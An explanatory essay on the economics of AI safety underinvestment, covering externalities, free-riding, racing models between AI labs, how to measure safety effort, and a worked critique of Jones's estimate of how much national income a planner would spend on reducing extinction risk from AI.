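# How far AI safety effort falls short of the social optimum

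## What does it mean to say that AI safety effort is underprovided?

AI safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and testing time that go into making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. These harms range from a chatbot that gives bad legal advice to an engineered virus or a system that escapes human control. Most of the people who would suffer them have no say in how much is spent on prevention, which is why many economists and AI researchers think too little effort goes into safety. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far larger than current spending. The opposing view is that customers, courts and the fear of scandal already push companies to roughly the right level, or that extra money would buy little extra safety.

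AI safety effort is underprovided, in the economist's sense, when companies, governments and charities together put in less than the social optimum, the amount that someone who weighed everybody's gains and losses would choose. The underprovision gap is the social optimum minus the actual effort. It can be zero, or negative if society is overspending. A small budget alone therefore doesn't show that effort is underprovided, since the optimum might be small too.

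### Where the planner stops

To find the optimum, economists imagine a social planner who counts the gains and losses of everyone affected. The planner adds safety effort as long as the next unit prevents more expected harm (the probability of the harm times its cost) than it costs, and stops when the two are equal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) states the same condition for accidents in general, defining the efficient level of care as the level at which a little more would cost as much as it adds to social welfare. Some risk remains at the optimum because eliminating it would cost more than the harm prevented.

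A company can follow the same rule and stop much earlier, because it counts only the harm to itself. The harm to others is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by about thirty governments, gives the example of AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

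An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two stopping points can be. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The developer can buy safety in packages that cost $100 million each, and each package halves the remaining risk. The developer would lose $10 billion in the catastrophe, which is everything it owns but only 1 percent of the damage.

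| Package | Risk left afterwards | Expected harm prevented, everyone | Developer's 1% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 2nd | 2.5% | $25 billion | $250 million |
| 3rd | 1.25% | $12.5 billion | $125 million |
| 4th | 0.625% | $6.25 billion | $62.5 million |
| 9th | 0.02% | $195 million | $2 million |
| 10th | 0.01% | $98 million | $1 million |

The developer buys three packages, because a fourth would cost it $100 million and save it an expected $62.5 million. The planner would buy nine, because it counts the whole $1 trillion. The developer therefore spends $300 million where the planner would spend $900 million. The additional $600 million would have prevented about $12.3 billion of expected harm.

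The developer bears a hundredth of the loss but spends a third of the optimum, because even a hundredth of the benefit of the first packages covers their cost. Suppose packages come in any size, and let *c* be the cost of halving the risk and *b* the developer's share of the loss. The planner keeps spending until the risk is *b* times the level at which the developer stops, so the gap between their spending is *c* × log₂(1/*b*). For a share of 1 percent, the gap is the cost of about 6.6 halvings. Raising the share tenfold, to 10 percent, only cuts the gap in half, to about 3.3 halvings.

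The size of the gap depends heavily on the effectiveness of spending, meaning how far a given amount lowers the risk. If each package removes only 5 percent of the remaining risk instead of half, the developer buys nothing, because the first package would save it $50 million and cost $100 million. The planner still buys 77 packages, for $7.7 billion. If each package removes less than a thousandth of the risk, the planner buys nothing either, and the gap is zero even though the danger is as great as before. The size of the danger alone therefore does not determine the size of the gap.

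*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose how far to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The planner faces the same problem as the firm, but with the loss multiplied by 1 + *e*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders for each dollar of harm to the firm. (In the example above, *e* is 99.) The model also includes a case that the example leaves out, in which *e* is large enough that the planner may prefer to lower the risk by not deploying the system at all, even though the firm would deploy it.

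The 1 percent figure for a developer's share is a guess, because nobody has measured it. A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets would not cover its victims' claims. Trout asked which AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could feasibly cover. Based on mid-2025 finances, companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft clearly could, and many of the startups plausibly could not. He concluded, to his own surprise, that limited assets are not the main distortion in the industry. But for losses of around $1 trillion, 50 times as large, limited assets would matter even for some very rich firms.

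### Putting a price on deaths

The trillion dollars in the example could stand for 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price small changes in the risk of death, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Economists infer it from how people trade money against small risks, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) cites job choices and consumer purchases as examples. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

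Governments value a safety rule by multiplying the number of deaths it is expected to prevent by a dollar value per life. A rule that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of a million people prevents 100 expected deaths, so at $10 million a life it is worth up to $1 billion. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this method to AI and finds that removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. He starts from that figure to estimate what a planner should spend.

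The $10 million figure is out of date. The US Department of Transportation (2021) keeps a table, last revised in March 2026, which puts the value at $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. At the newer value, the catastrophe in the example costs $1.42 trillion and the planner buys a tenth package, a small change compared with what errors about effectiveness can cause. The figure also may not hold for large risks. It comes from evidence on risks of one in thousands or less, and people cannot pay more than they have, so applying it to a 10 or 50 percent chance of death extrapolates far beyond the data.

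Willingness to pay is also different from the optimum. It is the most people would give up to remove a risk entirely, which in the example is $100 billion, or 10 percent of $1 trillion. The planner spends only $0.9 billion. Willingness to pay puts a ceiling on sensible spending, but it doesn't measure how much safety a dollar buys.

### One developer, all developers, everyone

The example so far has had only one developer. When there are several, they have another reason to underspend, because part of what safety work produces is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the inputs to safety work from its results. Inputs such as chips, funding and skilled researchers are ordinary private goods, so when one lab hires a researcher, its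 rivals can't use her time. But what she learns about how models fail tends to spread through the field. Each company can therefore wait for others to pay for the research, which economists call free-riding, and total spending falls below the optimum.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, is more hopeful about cooperation. It observes that some safety advances give their owner little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Companies therefore lose little by sharing such work, but they also have less reason to fund it.

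Now put three developers in the example. Each would lose $10 billion in the catastrophe, and a package lowers the risk for all of them, whoever buys it. There are three different answers to the question of how much safety is enough:

| Whose losses count | Share of the damage | Packages | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's | 1% | 3 | $300 million |
| All three developers' | 3% | 4 | $400 million |
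| Everyone's | 100% | 9 | $900 million |

The middle row is a common rule, a single limit that binds every developer and serves their joint interest. Here it closes one-sixth of the gap. Writers on AI often treat the last two rows as the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models two firms racing to deploy advanced AI. Its "social planner" counts the loss from ruin twice, once for each firm. Nobody outside the two firms loses anything in the model, so this planner's optimum is the developers' joint benchmark.

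The common rule in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, maximises the labs' joint payoff. Gan warns that this is not the social optimum, because it leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone outside the labs. Counting outsiders' losses argues for more caution than the labs would jointly choose, while counting what customers gain from having better AI sooner argues for less.

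A single developer can also have more reason to invest in safety than its industry as a whole. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one supplier's AI model. Accidents cost a firm money, so a firm with a safer product has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Across the industry, the rivals' losses mostly cancel out that firm's gain. With three firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas give each firm 2.3 times as much incentive to invest in safety as the firms have jointly, and slightly more than is needed to maximize market welfare. The supplier of the underlying model may still invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and his measure of market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents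 do to consumers. Within those limits, the result suggests that competition can raise safety effort as well as lower it.

### What to count

An outsider could in principle measure actual safety effort in money, people, computing power or testing time, and these measures can give different results. Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff who cost $1 million each a year, and spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute, the computing power used to develop models rather than serve customers. If 150 of the staff work on safety and use 4 percent of the compute, the developer's safety share is 15 percent of research staff, 4 percent of R&D compute and about 6 percent of the two budgets combined. All three figures are correct, so a press officer could cite 15 percent and a critic 4 percent.

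The mismatch arises because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, while much safety research consists of people running small experiments and reading the results. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own split of computing power in September 2026, it cautioned that the compute share does not directly show its overall safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Testing time is an even odder input, because providing more of it mainly means delaying the release. A developer can hire twice as many testers and still give them only a week with the finished model.

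"Safety" covers several kinds of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Inside a company, safety work is harder to separate from other work. The clearest case is alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block help with weapons, also protect the company from lawsuits. Security that stops thieves from copying a model protects both the public and the company's most valuable asset.

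Human-feedback training is the hardest to classify, because it makes a model both less toxic and more pleasant to use. Developers have people rate the model's answers, then train it towards the answers the raters prefer. Tsoy counts this as safety investment. If the imaginary developer spends a further 10 percent of its R&D compute on such training, counting that compute as safety raises safety's share of the combined budget from 6 percent to 14 percent, even though the developer's spending is the same.

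Work that pays for itself can still count as safety effort, because the social planner does not care why a risk went down. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that research can reduce large-scale risks while serving other goals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one the "safety tax". It notes that this tax can be small or even absent where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. Safety work in such markets needs little outside encouragement. Underprovision is more likely where the tax is high and the benefit goes to people other than those who pay it.

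Most importantly, both sides of the comparison should cover the same risks. Jones's optimum concerns a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Comparing it with a company's total safety spending, including politeness training, would make the gap look smaller than it is. Counting only alignment salaries would
leave out security and misuse work that lowers the same risk.

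## Why would competing developers choose less safety than a planner?

The invented developer in the last section spent too little on safety because it would suffer only 1 percent of the damage. Competition gives it another reason to spend less, because safety work takes money, chips and time away from improving the product, and a rival may take the lead in the meantime. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races since 2013. Each model predicts that, under some conditions, developers will choose less safety than a planner would, but the models differ on how much less and on whether more competitors widen the gap.

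The models concern catastrophes that would hit every competitor, whoever caused them. Tsoy's model instead concerns ordinary errors, and in that model competition can raise safety effort.

### A race in which caution costs nothing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the race that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

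Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so this lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because winning is worth less when disaster is more likely. Teams therefore stop cutting where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

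A planner would choose complete safety. If all teams raised *s* to 1 together, the most capable one would still win, nobody would lose time, and the disaster would never happen. So the race accounts for the entire 50 or 80 percent risk. The model demonstrates the effect clearly but estimates its size poorly, because real precautions require money and time even when everybody takes them. The result is also sensitive to how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams choose complete safety without any agreement, while five still run a 60 percent risk.

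If each team in the two-team example learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. However, a later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that public knowledge of capabilities improves welfare when a small lead has less effect on who wins.

### Cheaper chips and more firms

Armstrong and colleagues' teams receive their capability by luck. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers buy it in the form of compute, which they split between performance and safety. Let *X*ₚ be the compute for performance and *X*ₛ the compute for safety. Then

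performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

odds of avoiding disaster *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the extra safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^α, but the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). The odds get worse if θ is greater than α/β. This is also the condition under which more expensive compute raises safety, because identical developers who face a higher price buy less of everything. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling all compute lowers odds of 4 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, so the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 23 percent. When θ is high, the risk can therefore rise as chips get cheaper, even if the developer's safety share stays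 constant.

Jensen and colleagues tested this condition by computer at many parameter values but did not prove it. They also did not calculate a planner's optimum, so their model gives the direction in which safety moves but not the size of the gap. In their model, a modest subsidy to one developer can increase the risk. A very large subsidy pushes the risk towards zero, because rivals can no longer threaten that developer's lead and it can be careful without falling behind.

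Safety also depends on how many firms compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. When more firms divide the pool, each spends proportionally more of its share on speed and less on safety, so artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks) arrives sooner and with a higher risk. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had dropped out, so a firm may as well stay in and hope to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared catastrophe similarly cancels out of each firm's decision about when to deploy.

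A year earlier, one of the three had reached a different answer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded that two competitors are the worst case and that further ones reduce recklessness. In his model, the danger depends only on the least restrained developer, so an extra competitor adds no new source of risk, but it makes a small loosening of restraint less likely to decide who wins. By his formula, the pressure to loosen peaks at two developers whenever winning is worth less to them than avoiding the catastrophe. In the later model, extra firms split a fixed pool and each puts more of its share into speed. I would not infer much about the gap from the number of companies until it is clear which model fits the industry better.

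### Racing through the takeoff in 18 months

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes speed itself the danger. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability *F* runs from 0 to 1 over this period. Each lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, is

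λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*)

The term *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. The term *k* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both. When 5 percent of compute goes to safety, a year of research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

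Slowing down therefore has two effects. A lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed at that level. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. A lab accepts the delay if that value exceeds what the month costs it, and the cost has three parts:

- Profits that arrive later are worth less. Gan sets this at 0.25 percent a month.
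- A lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. This raises the reduction it demands to 0.75 percent.
- A lab that slows down is less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, and the prize is half of what the labs have at stake. This adds 7.5 percent.

A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a cut of only 0.25 points is enough, because the hazard to all three labs counts and some lab wins the prize whatever the pace. The next table shows the result of applying each threshold. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

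| Situation | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for leadership | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A research share of 0.06 percent doesn't quite stop research, because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By month 69, that share amounts to more than three times the research compute that the racing labs start with. But investors might not keep paying for such growth if models improved so slowly, and then the common rule would take even longer.

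The 69-point gap has two causes, the contest between labs and each lab's failure to count all the hazard it adds. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Gan's average over both orders is 65 percent.

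### What a safety share misses

The race just described holds safety at 5 percent of compute. Gan also forces every lab to spend 25 percent on safety and lets them choose their speed again:

| Chance of catastrophe | 5% safety share | 25% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule on speed | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute removes 21 percentage points of risk, while a speed rule shared by all labs removes 69. The difference is partly because labs speed up when research is safer. Hurrying is then less risky, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute and finish in about 16 months. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent under Gan's equations.

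In this model, most of the underprovision gap would remain even after the safety share rose fivefold, because the outcome depends most on how many months safety research can run ahead of capability. The safety share alone would therefore overstate the industry's progress, and estimating the gap requires figures on speed as well as budgets.

The contrast depends heavily on assumptions, though. In Gan's model, half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the compute therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast, while the common rule gives it nearly four times as long. If safety research scaled better with compute, an observer could learn more from the share. (Gan treats the division of compute within a single lab in a companion paper.) A common rule also helps less if nobody will wait 69 months. If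 it can delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent, not far below the risk with a 25 percent safety share.

Gan applies the same numbers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the pace of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce risk by raising safety effort, within roughly the limits of the table above. Writing the accord into law would make the audits binding but still let the labs set their own pace. The model does not cover how well the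 audits would work.

### How much rests on the inputs

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents both as an assumed scenario. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The contest has to account for any hurry that impatience and the shared hazard can't explain, so its large role at the racing pace is partly built into the model.

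If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. The gap shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the average share of it due to the contest falls to 44 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails. Impatience and the shared hazard would then push labs past 50 percent research even without a prize, so no strength of contest can reproduce the assumed race. This is a serious limit, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. He replies that a risk that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general forecast, which seems right but doesn't establish that the full-speed risk is above 12 percent.

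The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, which makes each month of exposure worse and rushing more attractive. The argument for slowing down also requires safety knowledge to accumulate during the takeoff. If it doesn't, delay only adds exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

The common rule also leaves out everyone outside the labs, and the hurdles in the first table indicate how much this could matter. Suppose a planner thought that each month without advanced AI destroyed 2.75 percent of everything at stake, for instance because patients die waiting for cures. On Gan's curve, that planner would stop at 37 months and accept a 33 percent risk. A planner who gave great weight to lives outside the labs would require even less hazard reduction per month than the common rule does, and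 would wait longer than 69 months.

### Restraint without a rule

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm which credibly commits to a slower, safer path should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model this response is weak. If one lab drops to the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut their shares from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

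Publication works better in theory. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of what it added to the shared frontier. Gan shows that labs would then voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they release also reaches foreign rivals, so publication would achieve less.

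In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. Real companies can watch each other and react, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this can sustain restraint. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, at a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold advances at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, but the hazard rises with its distance above it. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

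If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard of racing, suitably averaged, is below this cutoff, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. When the hazard is above a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not stable. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

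At low hazard, both firms earn more by racing than by keeping to the threshold, so racing is not a coordination failure, and a rule written in their joint interest would not stop it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and a planner who also counted the public's losses might still want them to slow down. In the middle range of hazard, the firms do have a coordination problem, which they could solve if each kept to the safe pace while the other did and raced forever once the other broke away. This threat works only if each firm earns more from permanent restraint than from a permanent race.

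In the middle range, restraint also survives only if the lag between a company's internal use of a new model and its release is short enough. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead that its rival cannot undo. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track internal models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but in their older model teams choose their safety only once, so learning about a rival can tempt them to cut corners and gives them no chance to respond to a rival's cuts.

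In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold advances regardless of what firms do, so they do not choose safety effort. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

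## How much of national income would a planner spend?

Estimating the social optimum requires a value for the lives at stake, the probability of losing them, and an estimate of how much a dollar of safety work lowers that probability. Jones (2025) combines the three and finds that, under his central assumptions, a planner would spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The figure appears to result from a units error that counts one year of spending against ten years of risk reduction. When both are counted over ten years, the same assumptions give an optimum of zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 2.4 percent.

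The latest version of Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) is a chapter in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The chapter's abstract repeats the main claims of the working paper. The equations and results below come from version 0.5 of the working paper, dated March 2025.

### The pandemic as a yardstick

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, or about 0.3 percent of the population by his estimate. The country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many AI experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3 percent. If it was reasonable to give up 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile to reduce the risk from AI.

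Jones admits that the analogy has many limits and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. It has two further problems. First, the 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, but the benefit of the precautions is the deaths they prevented. Second, the pandemic loss happened only once, and 4 percent of one year's GDP is only 0.4 percent a year when spread over the ten years in which Jones expects the AI risk to materialize.

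The pandemic response also cost far less than the value of a statistical life would justify. It cost 4 percent of GDP, or $3,400 per person when GDP per person is about $85,000, while removing a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 at $10 million a life. Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier estimated what society would pay to avoid Covid deaths altogether. They assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and arrived at 28 percent of GDP, about seven times the actual loss. The AI model is closely related to theirs, which is why it also produces large numbers.

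### What the planner chooses

The planner in the model looks after a typical American and takes the development of AI as given. (Jones's 2024 paper asked instead how much risk is worth running for faster growth, and Growiec and Prettner also weigh AI's benefits against catastrophe.) There is one danger, extinction, and it either happens at the end of a period of *T* years or never. During the period the planner divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*, so as to maximize

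*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

The first term is the satisfaction people get from consumption during the period. The second is the value of the rest of their lives, *V*, discounted by β because it comes later and multiplied by the chance of surviving. The risk of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises.

The planner stops when the last dollar of consumption given up costs as much satisfaction as it saves in expected life:

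*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption per person, which was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, which Jones offers as a cautious first estimate.

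The elasticity is a guess. In his July 2025 slides, Jones used an elasticity ten times as high and a risk ten times as low, which gives 1.8 percent again. The elasticity also can't be fixed in advance, because it depends on how much the planner already spends. To solve the problem properly, Jones needs a formula for the whole curve:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × *e*^(−α*x*)

Without any safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The exponent α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones derives α from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year.

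| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that is removable, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life today | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk comes due, *T* | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At baseline, if the United States spent a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, it would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones presents this as a fairly pessimistic view of safety spending. He cites no evidence for it, and he ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is.

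Two more assumptions reduce how much the planner spends. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the more people have given up, the more they mind giving up another dollar (if consumption halved, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much). Jones leaves future generations out of the baseline to show that even a selfish population should want to spend.

### From 15.8 percent to zero

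With these inputs, the planner would spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The three factors at that point are an elasticity of 0.275, a risk of 0.67 percent and a life worth about 103 years' consumption. The value of a life is below 180 years' consumption because the risk is ten years away, when people will have fewer years left, and because the spending makes each remaining dollar more valuable.

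At half the risk, roughly that of Covid-19, the optimum is 8.3 percent. In all twelve cases that Jones works through, it is above 5 percent. He then runs 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges above, and repeats the exercise with two changes:

| Simulations | Average optimum, share of GDP | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
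| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk anywhere from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

A third of the baseline runs give zero because in them the first dollar of safety spending prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. In the model later dollars do even less, so the planner never starts. Jones reduces this to a rule of thumb. Let *W* be the willingness to pay to get rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. Spending is zero if

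ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

For the baseline, Jones reasons that a 40-year-old with a $10 million life will have three-quarters of it left in ten years. After discounting, that is worth about 120 years of consumption. A 1% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 1.2 years, and half the risk is removable, so *W* is 0.6. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the removable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, or the risk a tenth as large, it would drop below 1 and the planner would spend nothing. The zeros therefore come from small risks, from risks that money can't remove, and from combinations of the two. The drop to zero is steep, as Jones finds that the boundary between zero and some spending nearly coincides with the boundary for spending half a percent of GDP.

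### Ten years of results for one year's cost

That rule should not include the factor *T*, because spending for ten years multiplies the cost as well as the benefit. Spending a year's GDP on safety removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so removing half is worth 0.3, less than a third of what the planner would pay.

The baseline result has the same problem in dollars. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about $23,000 with Jones's own adjustments for age and discounting. The spending also exceeds willingness to pay, since even removing the risk completely would be worth only 0.6 years' income.

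The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. A footnote sets one year's GDP equal to 1/*T*, so one unit of income in the risk formula is the country's income over the whole period. But the formula uses 180 for the value of life, which is measured in single years of income. In ten-year units it should be 18. As written, the model overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the money the planner gives up.

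The recalculation below is new and does not come from Jones or his critics. It uses Jones's equation and inputs, except that it divides the value of life by the number of years in the period. Without that change, the equation reproduces all twelve of his published figures.

| Case | Jones, share of GDP a year | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
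| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Risk comes due in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| Risk comes due in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
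| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In some of the cases where the planner spends nothing, spending is almost worthwhile. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, the first dollar returns 98 cents, so slightly better odds would lead the planner to spend. The baseline is further from breaking even, with a first-dollar return of 42 cents.

The correction raises the level of risk at which spending makes sense but does not rule out spending. With a ten-year horizon, every result in Jones's paper now applies to a risk ten times as large. At baseline effectiveness, the planner spends nothing until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. The optimum is 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk, the same share the paper gave for a 1 percent risk.

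Risks of 5 or 10 percent are not extreme, since they match the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. He chose 1 percent to be conservative, and with the units corrected, that choice determines the answer. But the survey figures can't be put directly into the model, which uses the chance of extinction within about ten years if nobody spends anything on safety. A researcher's overall estimate may cover a longer period and assume some safety work.

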